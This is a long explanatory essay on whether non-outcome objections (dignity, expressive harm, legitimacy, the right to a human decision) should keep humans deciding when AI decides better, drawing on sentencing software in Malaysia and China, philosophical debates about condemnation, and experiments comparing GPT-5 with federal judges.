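# Non-consequentialist objections to letting AI make weighty decisions when it decides better than people

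## The objections and how to test them

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in weighty decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person's liberty, life, health, income or standing, or that bind the public. Most of the debate concerns mistakes, such as skewed risk scores or benefits stopped in error. In a smaller body of work, philosophers and legal scholars assume that the AI decides better than people do. Some of them hold that a human should still make certain decisions about a person.

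Others think this view is both wrong and expensive. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city replaced a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes with human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

### Reasons that depend on results and reasons that do not

The outcome-based argument for letting AI decide is that whoever or whatever produces the best results should make the decision. It requires only a measure of results. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) describes its political appeal as the prospect of legal services that are at least as good as those people provide, and much faster and cheaper.

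A non-consequentialist objection does not rest on the results of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives a standard illustration. Five people will die unless they get new organs, and a surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and using that patient's organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, even though four more people would live, and they don't reach that view by finding some overlooked harm. The objections to AI deciders have the same form, though the supposed wrong is far less grave. They concern how a person deserves to be treated, or who has the standing to decide, so they can survive when the results improve. Someone who holds one of them can still care a good deal about results.

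Four of these objections recur. One appeals to human dignity, the equal worth that every person keeps even when others fail to respect it. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone facing a life sentence, or losing cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. On this view, the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts judged the AI's decisions correct.

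A right to a human decision is a person's moral or legal right not to have a machine alone make certain decisions about them. European data protection law already contains a version. Defenders of the right have offered several grounds for it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines motives ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right has failed on every one.

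Expressive harm is a wrong that lies in what an act or practice conveys about a person, apart from its other effects. If a state kept human judges for disputes between companies but sent benefit claimants to software, the claimants could fairly conclude that officials did not think them worth the time. They could conclude this even if the software was right more often than the judges.

The objection from democratic legitimacy is that binding public decisions are legitimate because the people governed have an equal say in the power behind them and control over it, and a record of correct answers can't replace this. For example, a brilliant adviser whom nobody elected and nobody can dismiss has no authority to set a tax.

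### Advising, recommending and deciding

People use the word "deciding" for different things that AI does. It may only advise, as when a judge reads a risk score along with everything else in the file. Huq recounts that in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that such a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

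An AI may also recommend a decision that a person then signs. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses such a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada. The tool would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That would leave referees little time to read a hearing transcript, and signing would be easier than revising because only disagreement leads to an investigation.

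Human sign-off can range from a careful review to a mere signature. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. They may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

Finally, the AI may decide without anyone reviewing the case before the decision takes effect. People have still shaped the outcome, because designers chose what the system should predict and from which data. Huq infers that the dispute is about timing, namely whether a person must exercise judgement after the system has received the individual's case. Defenders of dignity can accept that description and still object, because a designer who set the weights two years earlier never considered this particular defendant.

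### What it means to outperform people

An AI outperforms people when it does better than human deciders by a stated standard, and the available standards depend on the task. When the task is to predict whether a released prisoner will commit another crime within two years, "outperforms" can mean "makes fewer errors", because the prediction can be checked once the two years are over. Predictions about people who stay in prison can't be checked this way. Counting errors is also too crude, because one kind of error keeps a harmless person locked up and another releases someone who goes on to hurt people. A system with fewer errors overall might make more of the worse kind, and follow-up data cannot show which kind is worse.

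Later events can't show whether a four-year prison sentence was just. An evaluator could measure how often the AI agrees with judges, but that treats the judges' decisions as correct, so the AI would score lower for avoiding a judge's prejudice. An evaluator could also measure consistency, which is a real virtue in a court, but a system that gave every burglar ten years would score perfectly. Any claim that an AI outperforms judges at sentencing depends on a particular view of what punishment is for, and people who study punishment disagree about that.

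Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, adds the problem of normative uncertainty. The people who commission a system may be unsure what it ought to do, even when they know all the facts and nobody disagrees with them. The usual remedy is to pick an objective and build it in, but Cox argues that this is a poor response because it ignores how much is at stake if the choice is wrong. Huq partly concedes the point and would keep machines out of decisions that call for morally charged judgements. Cox doubts that this exception is stable now that language models can imitate moral reasoning.

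### The equal-results test and the parity reply

The equal-results test shows what sort of objection one is dealing with. To apply it, one assumes that the AI decides at least as well as people by the relevant standard, then checks whether the objection still holds. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. If the check made such mistakes half as often as clerks do, a concern about accuracy would favour using it, but the objection that nobody had looked at Taylor's case before turning her down would be as strong as before.

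Worries about error no longer apply under this supposition, and neither does much of the worry about bias. If results are equal by a standard that includes fairness between groups, members of a group suffer no more wrongful refusals than they would under human deciders. But an objection to bias can remain even then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The racial rule adds a further burden, "the burden of not being respected". A scoring system that treats race as a ground for decision is open to that objection however accurate it is.

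The objection from opacity, the difficulty of knowing how a system reached its output, also has two parts. The first is the practical concern that opacity makes bias hard to detect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out. This concern disappears if the results are known to be good. The second is the thought that a state owes its reasons to the person it acts against, which applies even when the results are good. Error and bias still matter in practice. Real systems may make errors or be biased, and those are grounds for objecting to them without any philosophical argument.

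Any objection that survives the test must still answer the parity reply, which holds that human deciders have the same fault, so it cannot count against AI alone. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's use of this reply to objections about reason-giving. Police stops often come with no explicit justification, as do the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. Huq applies the reply to dignity as well. In a crowded welfare or criminal court, a powerful stranger ranks people in a hurry, airs their flaws in public and may act out of dislike, so an impersonal machine might be less humiliating.

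Cox extends the reply to conscientious judges, arguing that even they often fail to give what critics demand of opaque systems, an explanation that matches the actual grounds of the decision. Such a judge may be unsure which approach to the law is correct. If she responds rationally to that doubt, the reasons in her written opinion will often differ from the reasons for her decision. So this demand does not favour her over a machine.

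The parity reply works well against faults that humans and machines share to some degree, but less well against the objection that machines lack something altogether. An official who processes people like numbers is failing to give them recognition that the official could give, and the claimant can say so. If Susienka is right, an AI cannot give that recognition, however well it is built. Contemptuous officials show that having a human decide is not enough to ensure respect, but not that respect is possible without one. A supporter of Huq can answer that a claimant who will in fact get four contemptuous minutes gains nothing from the official's unused capacity to do better. The disagreement seems to be about whether a person needs actual recognition from whoever decides, or only the possibility of it.

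### Absolute objections, defeasible ones and regrets

An absolute objection to machine sentencing would forbid it whatever the gain. Kant took this attitude to moral duties in general, endorsing the saying that one should do justice though the world perish. A defeasible objection carries weight but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology describes threshold views, on which a prohibition holds until the consequences of obeying it become dire. For example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps one may to save a thousand. It is hard to explain why the threshold should be a thousand and not nine hundred. Anyone who would let an AI take over once it is "much" better than people faces the same problem. On one variant, the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. That would fit AI decisions rather well, since automating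 parking fines should take less justification than automating life sentences.

The mildest kind of objection accepts that the AI should decide. It holds only that this overrides a duty, which is regrettable and still calls for an apology or some compensation. An agency that took this view would automate its decisions and then owe claimants something for it, perhaps a person to talk to afterwards.

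Susienka's own conclusion seems defeasible. Susienka holds that people should be "leery" of handing over high-stakes decisions, and that a right to a human decision should cover at least some of them, with public deliberation to set its limits.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions whose right answers later become clear. Its staff would get 120 wrong, and an AI would get 40 wrong. The two sets of errors only partly overlap.

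| Staff decide | AI decides | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 870 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

Switching to the AI prevents 90 errors and introduces 10, a net gain of 80. Give a wrong decision a weight of 1. Now suppose that having a machine decide is itself a wrong, of weight *w*, and that all 1,000 people suffer it, including the 870 whose cases come out right either way. The switch costs 1,000*w* and gains 80, so the sides balance when

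1,000*w* = 80, that is, *w* = 0.08.

Anyone who thinks a machine decision is more than 8% as bad as a wrong decision should keep the staff, and anyone who puts it lower should switch to the AI. This threshold is the gap between the staff's 12% error rate and the AI's 4%. A flawless AI would raise it only to 0.12, so a person who sets *w* at 0.2 would still have no reason to switch. If, as the parity reply holds, a rushed human hearing carries an indignity of its own, of weight *h*, then the figure to compare with 0.08 is *w* − *h*, which may be tiny or negative.

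Many non-consequentialists would reject this calculation whatever its result. It treats wrongs as bad outcomes and adds them up, which is already outcome-based reasoning. Also, no one suffers the total of 1,000*w*, because each person suffers only *w*.

The best-known alternative is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Only individuals' own reasons count towards rejecting a principle, so we compare complaints, meaning objections that a particular person can make on their own behalf, one at a time. Many people with small complaints cannot combine them to outweigh one person's large complaint. The 870 who would get a correct decision either way therefore cannot combine any complaints they have to outweigh that of someone whom the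 staff would have wronged.

The largest complaints, however, are against switching to the AI. Each of the 90 gets a wrong decision if the staff stay and a machine decision if they go, so each has a complaint of 1 − *w* against keeping the staff. Each of the 10 would get a correct decision from a person but a wrong one from a machine, so each has a complaint of 1 + *w* against the switch. However small *w* is, the second complaint is larger, so comparing complaints strictly one by one favours keeping the staff. This would hold even if only one person got a wrong decision because of the switch.

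Derek Parfit objected to results of this type because the same reasoning would put sparing one person a hundred years of agony before sparing a million people a hundred years less a day. Contractualists can reply that burdens so nearly equal are on a par, and that numbers may then break the tie. Their argument uses a case from John Taurek, in which a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one. If the lifeguard tosses a coin, one of the five can protest that this treats her as if she weren't there, since the lone swimmer's claim cancels only one of theirs. If the claims of the 10 cancel those of 10 of the 90 in the same way, 80 people are left with claims that nobody on the other side matches. The agency should then switch, provided *w* is small enough for 1 + *w* and 1 − *w* to count as roughly equal. Critics have challenged the argument about the swimmers,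 and a sceptic may well suspect that it still adds up different people's claims.

These comparisons judge the switch by how people actually fare, which philosophers call *ex post*. It can also be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows which group they will fall into. If everyone runs the same risk, the switch cuts each person's chance of a wrong decision from 12% to 4% but imposes a burden of *w*, so each can accept it for their own sake when *w* is below 0.08. This is the same figure as before, but reaching it no longer requires adding one person's burden to another's. Bastian Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, thinks it unhelpful to frame the debate as a choice between *ex ante* and *ex post*. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live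 under.

Each of the 10 can object that a person would have got their case right. This is true, but if the staff had stayed, each of the 90 could have objected that the AI would have got theirs right. The 10 would also find their claim very hard to prove. Of the 40 people whom the AI wrongs, 30 would have done no better with the staff, and because the staff never decided these cases, nobody can tell who the other 10 are. The 10 can also object that no human being considered them, but so can the other 990.

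Their position is much stronger if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose all 10 have irregular work histories that the staff understand and the AI misreads. Then they faced worse odds from the start, and an agency that knew this and switched anyway accepted worse decisions for them in exchange for better ones for everyone else. They could reasonably insist that the agency send cases like theirs to a person. If the errors are random, the 10 can reasonably ask for less, mainly a way to have mistakes found and corrected, which the other 30 need just as much.

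## Criminal sentencing: whether a machine can condemn

The law usually lets a judge choose from a wide range of sentences for a given crime, and judges choose differently. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge sent drug offenders to prison for twice as many months as a colleague did in similar cases. Researchers have found comparable gaps in Massachusetts and California. Judges may agree on what matters, such as the quantity of drugs and the offender's record, and still weigh them differently. They also don't always know what sentences their colleagues impose.

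An offender assigned to the harsher of two judges has a strong complaint, because nothing about the crime or the offender explains the longer sentence. Software that treated like cases alike would remove that complaint, so the outcome-based argument for using AI is strong in sentencing. But a criminal court also has to tell people that they have done wrong, and some philosophers doubt that software can do this.

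### Sentencing software in Malaysia and China

Courts in the Malaysian state of Sabah began using sentencing software in February 2020. According to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020), the aim was parity in sentencing, and the software at first covered only drug possession and rape. In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the software to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the judge enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The software recommends a range of sentences based on comparable past cases in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak.

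Judges don't have to follow the recommendation, and some haven't. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the software recommended ten months in prison for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed twelve, partly to give "a clear message to the offenders out there", and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined someone RM1,800 for voluntarily causing hurt when the software had recommended RM800 to RM1,000. But in a 2025 appeal, the High Court upheld the ten months that the software had recommended for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The software had recommended the same sentence for Denis, who had one-seventh of that amount, though other differences between the two offenders may explain this.

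For *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, Chandran interviewed Hamid Ismail, a lawyer whose client was sentenced in Sabah with the help of AI software. Ismail thought the practice unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for it. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings.

Chinese courts have tried sentencing software since 2006. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, judges in some cities can now select factors in a drink-driving case, such as the driver's blood alcohol level, and see the average sentence in similar past cases. They may disregard it. In Jiangsu province, however, the high court's platform compares the actual sentence with the predicted one and issues a warning when the gap passes a fixed threshold. Like Nevada's plan for benefit claims, this draws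 attention to a decision only when the person and the software disagree.

The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes Shanghai's "206" system, which covers the whole criminal process, from pretrial detention to sentencing recommendations. Prosecutors may show its predictions to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea. According to data from the city's prosecutors in the University of Cologne's *Smart Courts Smart Governance Series*, judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of the others. The software may have helped prosecutors ask for fairer sentences, or it may only have helped them guess what judges would accept, since it learned from judges' past decisions.

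None of these courts lets software impose a sentence by itself. In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which remain in force, treat AI as an aid to judges. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). India may adopt a stricter rule. *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi 2026) describes a draft that would prohibit using AI to reach decisions.

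### Thomsen's argument for automated sentencing

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends something that all these courts avoid, namely software whose output ordinarily settles the sentence. People would keep some influence. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still have to tell the software whether there were mitigating circumstances, for example. The argument runs as follows:

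1. Properly designed software would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence.
3. We therefore have a moral reason to use the software.
4. We ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
5. If there is a reason for a method, and all else is equal, the balance favours that method.

It follows that, all else equal, courts ought to use properly designed software.

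Most of the dispute is about whether software would come closer to the just sentence. One objection is that every case is unique and no program can allow for everything in it. Thomsen replies that most of what makes a case unique, such as the victim's favourite brand of cereal, has no bearing on the sentence. Human judges need a theory of just sentencing to pick out the features that matter, just as programmers do. Software then combines those features more reliably than people, who tend to use mental shortcuts when they weigh many things at once and to rationalise the answer afterwards.

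This leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever enters the features. Two judges who hear the same apology may disagree about whether the offender is sorry. If remorse shortens the sentence, the offender could serve more or fewer months depending on which judge enters the data, so some of the disparity between judges returns.

Thomsen wants people to write the software by hand from a theory of just sentencing, rather than have it learn from past cases. Machine learning suits problems like forecasting rain, because the records show whether it rained. Court records show which sentences judges gave but not which were just, and Thomsen thinks courts have punished too harshly, often dramatically so. Software that learned from these records would at best repeat the injustice more consistently. The argument therefore gives little support to the Malaysian software, or to the Chinese systems that learn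 from past judgments.

Ryberg shows that over-punishment weakens even the case for consistency. Suppose that two burglars each deserve six months, but one judge gives eight months and another gives sixteen. Software that pulled both judges to the average would give each burglar twelve months. The disparity would be gone, but together the burglars would serve as much undeserved time as before. Equal treatment might still have some value in itself, but Ryberg objects that nobody has worked out how much it matters compared with giving people what they deserve. Equal treatment can't always come first, since a court that has given one petty thief twenty years should not give the next one twenty years to match.

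The burglar who would have got eight months can also ask why his sentence should rise to correct somebody else's. A court could avoid this by using the average only as a ceiling. Each shortened sentence would then enter the data and lower the average further, which people who think courts over-punish would welcome up to a point.

Writing the program by hand raises the question of whose theory to write in. Retributivists, for example, want offenders to get what they deserve, while consequentialists look to effects such as deterrence. Thomsen suggests weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. In his example, theories with probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, so the software would impose

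0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

An average is one possible compromise. It minimises the expected squared error, and so gives extra weight to large errors. The best compromise is 135 days if every day of error is equally bad in either direction, but 30 days if a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few. Thomsen acknowledges that many theories regard over-punishment as the worse error and that a proper model could give very different results. Even so, more than three months of someone's liberty would depend on a technical choice that few people outside the project would notice.

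Thomsen worries most about politics. In some countries, politicians appeal to a poorly informed public by promising ever harsher punishment, a practice criminologists call penal populism, and judges use their discretion to soften its effect. Sentencing software produced under the same politicians would probably be at least as harsh as the current law, with no judge to moderate it. Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that perhaps we ought not to try it.

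That worry is about results, so it fails the equal-results test. But the argument also requires that all else be equal. Thomsen examines privacy, transparency and bias, and finds that software need not do worse than judges on any of them, but he does not examine what a criminal sentence communicates.

### How to tell whether the software is better

In separate work, Ryberg asks when an algorithm performs well enough at sentencing to replace people. When an algorithm predicts reoffending, one kind of error may be worse than the other, but he argues that nobody can say how much worse without knowing how the court will respond to the prediction. If wrongly predicting that an offender will commit another crime adds a year in prison, how serious the error is depends partly on whether that year pushes the sentence above the maximum the crime deserves.

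Ryberg compares software's sentences with a judge's by asking which are better according to the best ethical theory of punishment. He finds this standard more plausible than agreement with human judges, which he rejects. But philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and most theories give little guidance on how much to punish. The principle that worse crimes deserve heavier sentences would allow 25 years for petty theft, provided that every worse crime got more. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading retributivist, holds that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes, and other retributivists disagree about how to set the scale. If a judge gives eight months and the software gives six, no accepted theory can settle which is better. Courts that only take the software's advice face the same difficulty, because they can't tell whether the advice has improved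 their sentences.

Consistency is one of the easier things to compare. No serious theory of punishment justifies a sentence that depends on the judge's mood, and an evaluator could test for such effects by giving judges the same case file twice. Software might easily pass that test and still give sentences that are far too harsh.

Vincent Chiao, a legal theorist who favours sentencing software, thinks it should be compared with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal. They seem right about the length of sentences, but we don't need to know the ideal length to see that a sentence shouldn't depend on the judge's mood.

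### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

A parking fine and a fine for theft may be equal, but only the fine for theft condemns someone as a wrongdoer. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made this difference central to his account of punishment in the 1960s. Punishment imposes a burden, as a mere penalty does, but it also expresses resentment and disapproval. Feinberg thought this expression let a state do things that the burden alone could not. For instance, if a pilot attacks another country's plane, his government can disavow the attack by punishing him, while a state that leaves a certain kind of killing unpunished seems to accept it.

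If punishment serves to express condemnation, a court can cause an expressive harm even when every sentence is the right length. It can do this without hurting anyone's feelings, just as an insult is still an insult when its target doesn't speak the language. What a practice conveys depends on shared understandings as well as private intentions, so a judge can insult a defendant without meaning to.

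The philosopher Isaac Taylor applies Feinberg's idea to sentencing. In Taylor's example, Judge Judy considers everything relevant in a case and decides on a sentence, while Judge Joe has resolved to always follow an algorithm. Both impose the same sentence for the same crime, so the example already applies the equal-results test. Taylor holds that only Judy condemns the offender.

Taylor's main reason is that Joe has given up control over what he expresses. If Joe gives one burglar twelve months and another six, the difference doesn't express an opinion that the first burglary was worse, because Joe hasn't compared them. Taylor also thinks that Joe lacks the negative attitude to the offender that real condemnation involves. His last reason is that condemnation must come from someone who speaks for the community. He argues that the algorithm's designers, not the public, are responsible for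 its recommendations, and that if it learned from data, perhaps nobody is.

Ryberg doubts that the sentencing process has to condemn anyone. The court has already convicted the offender by then, and some theorists think the conviction itself condemns. On Feinberg's account, the punishment does too. If an offender deserves the condemnation that two years in prison expresses, two years in prison will convey it however the judge arrived at the figure.

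A conviction alone can't show how strongly an act is condemned, because a verdict of guilty of assault may cover both a shove and a savage beating. The length of the sentence marks the difference. Whether it can do so when nobody has judged how bad the assault was depends on what condemnation is. If a teacher enters whatever grade some software gives, a university will still read a B on a pupil's report as it reads any other B. But if the pupil asks whether the teacher thought the essay was good, the teacher has no answer. Ryberg's reply works if condemnation is a public sign with a fixed meaning, like the grade, but fails if it is like the teacher's opinion.

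Feinberg's definition allows the attitudes behind a punishment to belong either to the authority that punishes or to the people in whose name it acts. This helps Ryberg's case, since the public disapproves of burglary whoever sets the sentence. It helps less when one burglar gets twelve months and another gets six, because most of the public has never heard of either of them.

Ryberg also points out that judges often lack the attitude that Taylor requires. Few are indignant about a minor theft, and some pity the people they send to prison. If condemnation required indignation, human judges would often fail to condemn offenders. This parity reply succeeds against any requirement about feelings, but Taylor could require a judgement instead. A bored judge can still believe that the theft was wrong and that a month in prison is about right. Joe can also believe that the theft was wrong, but he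 has formed no view about whether a month is the right sentence.

Ryberg answers that version too. Some laws fix the exact fine for a minor offence, and many American judges have opposed the three-strikes laws they must apply. These judges did not reason their way to the sentence and may disagree with it, yet it would be odd to deny that they condemn the offender. The comparison holds up to a point, but in both cases a legislature chose the sentence, so elected representatives decided in public what the offence deserved, and the judge speaks for them.

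A legislature could do the same for the software that Thomsen wants by debating and enacting its weights. But if the software learned from old cases, no one decided that a burglary like this one deserves ten months. Its defenders might answer that judges collectively decided it through past cases, but those judges were sentencing other people. Taylor's objection is therefore stronger against the kind of software that courts actually use than against the kind that Thomsen defends.

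Joe also knows something about the offender. He may have presided when the court established guilt, and someone has to give the software the facts. So Ryberg thinks Joe can disapprove of the crime without having set the sentence. He compares Joe to a president who apologises to a minority for past mistreatment and lets an algorithm calculate the compensation. It is hard to believe that using the algorithm would make the apology less genuine.

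The president can mean the apology, and Joe can mean it when he tells a burglar that burglary is wrong. But compensation largely measures what the victims lost, which an accountant can estimate without any view on how sorry the president should be. On Feinberg's account, the length of a sentence measures how strongly the crime is condemned. A closer comparison would be a president who let an algorithm choose whether to call the mistreatment a mistake or an atrocity. People who learned of that might well doubt the apology.

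In Ryberg's version of the example, Judy and Joe use identical words, and neither the offender nor the public can tell them apart. But they are indistinguishable only while Joe keeps quiet about his policy. Similarly, a family might treasure a general's letter of condolence until they learned that a machine had composed and signed it, even though its words had not changed.

### When no judge is present

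Ryberg's replies concern a court in which Joe still sits. In a different case, a human court convicts a burglar, and an automated letter later sentences him to ten months in prison. No judge passes sentence here, so Joe's attitudes are irrelevant and the comparison with the president fails. The point about bored judges doesn't help much either, because a bored judge can still form an opinion of the crime, while a program that adds up weighted features has no opinions. A more advanced AI might have something like opinions, but it would still need the standing to express them for the community.

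One can still reply that the conviction expresses the condemnation, as long as people do the convicting. This reply is weaker where defendants plead guilty, because the court then has little to decide except the sentence. According to the University of Cologne, defendants admit guilt in return for leniency in 87% of criminal cases in China.

The reply that the punishment itself condemns also holds, at least for now. Prison is such a familiar mark of disgrace that ten months would shame the burglar whoever sent the letter. Speed cameras may not be a counterexample. Many drivers treat an automatic fine as a cost of driving, but they may treat a police officer's ticket in much the same way, so the triviality of the offence could explain their attitude better than the camera does. The more serious concern is that prison has its present meaning because people have long used it to condemn. If a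 state relied on automated letters for decades, that meaning could fade until people saw a prison term as a very large parking fine.

A legislature that enacted the program would have condemned each type of burglary in advance. Institutions can condemn things without any one person composing the message. A government, for example, can condemn an invasion in words that a junior official drafted, if a minister adopts them. So condemnation seems to depend more on a person with the standing to adopt the message than on a person who works out its content. But a legislature addresses everyone when it enacts a statute, so it can't tell a particular burglar that what he did to a particular family was wrong, or how wrong it was.

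If nobody condemns the burglar, the family has the clearer complaint. Taylor suggests that victims' self-respect may depend on other people recognising that the offender wronged them. Though he might seem lucky, the burglar can also object that the state has locked him up as it might fence off a hazard, without anyone treating him as a person who can answer for what he did. This complaint is about expressive harm and doesn't depend on Susienka's view that dignity requires whoever decides to appreciate what is at stake for him. The complaint would be stronger if the state kept judges in its higher courts and automated only the lower ones, which deal with people caught with a fraction of a gram of methamphetamine.

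These complaints can be outweighed. If a judge would have given the burglar eight months and the letter gives him the six he deserves, he would probably prefer the letter, and he does not seem to be overlooking anything. The family, however, gains nothing from his two extra months of freedom and may still want a person to acknowledge the wrong.

One compromise is for software to set the sentence and a judge to pronounce it. The judge can still condemn the offender if she knows the case, thinks the sentence fits and would have changed it otherwise. A clerk who read the sentence out could not, because a clerk only conveys a court's condemnation, and here there would be none to convey. A judge who meets these conditions might follow the software almost every time, but she would still differ from Joe, who decided to follow it before he had heard any of the cases.

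To do this she needs time and the freedom to disagree without penalty. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that Shenzhen's judges, who use an AI system to help process cases, handled an average of 744 each in 2025, or about three per working day. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system. The average covers cases of every kind, and many are surely simple, but a judge with that workload will often be tempted to do as Joe does.

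Letting judges change the sentence also brings back some of the disparity that the software was meant to remove, since different judges will change it differently. A court could limit this disparity by letting judges choose only within the software's range. In the Kuala Lumpur case, the magistrate would have had to choose a fine between RM800 and RM1,000. That range leaves room to mark the offence as mild or serious for its kind, and perhaps to do so sincerely, but it excludes the RM1,800 fine that the magistrate thought right.

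## GPT-5 against 61 federal judges: what a better legal decision is

It is hard to show which of two prison terms is more just, but many legal questions seem to have right answers. An earlier ruling may settle what the prosecution has to prove, or a rule may settle which state's law governs a car accident. On such questions, an AI could outperform judges at applying the law correctly, a standard lawyers already accept. University of Chicago law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran tested this by giving language models two cases that American federal judges had decided in earlier experiments.

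### A war-crimes appeal

The first test in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 judges. A court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

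Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the portrayal of the commander. Half the judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and half read one that supported reversing it. The commander either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His later conduct had no bearing on the legal question.

Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. When the precedent supported the conviction but the commander was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. Overall, the precedent had a significant effect on GPT-4o and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in a follow-up experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

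GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents, and these may have left out some of the cues about the commander's character. A few newer models that read the full documents did respond to sympathy, but most still decided more like the students than like the judges.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second test used an ordinary dispute, because judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given this dispute to 61 federal judges. A woman suffers severe injuries in a car accident while her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska would let her recover all of it, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The accident happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. The judge sits in a third state and must decide which law applies.

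Some of the judges sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favours the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more likeable, for example by changing a paramedic into a drug dealer.

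In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions 25 times. All 200 times, it gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct, while the judges gave that answer 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but two weaker models scored 50%.

| Where the court sits | Law it should apply, according to Klerman and Spamann | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
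|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | That of the place of the accident | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | That of the friends' home state | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Also, 200 runs of one model are more like one person answering 200 times than like 200 judges.

The larger problem is that most of the judges' supposed errors come from South Dakota, where Posner and Saran doubt there was only one right answer. Under the standard, courts must consider several factors, including where the injury happened, and may depart from the law of the home state. If South Dakota judges could legally reach either result, only three of the 61 judges were clearly wrong, all in Wyoming.

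But many of the South Dakota judges reached a permissible answer through mistaken reasoning. Of the 26 who did not apply the home state's law, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. This was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the legal test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. Posner and Saran quote one opinion as an example of reasonable discretion, but even there the judge suggests that the driver may have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison. According to the file, he had lived there all his life, and Posner and Saran's appendix lists the remark as a factual error.

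### Whether a judge should sometimes depart from the law

Posner and Saran describe GPT-5 as a formalist, meaning that it applies the law whatever the consequences. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality and policy, and many realists think they should. On this view, some of the judges' decisions that Klerman and Spamann counted as errors may have been attempts to do justice.

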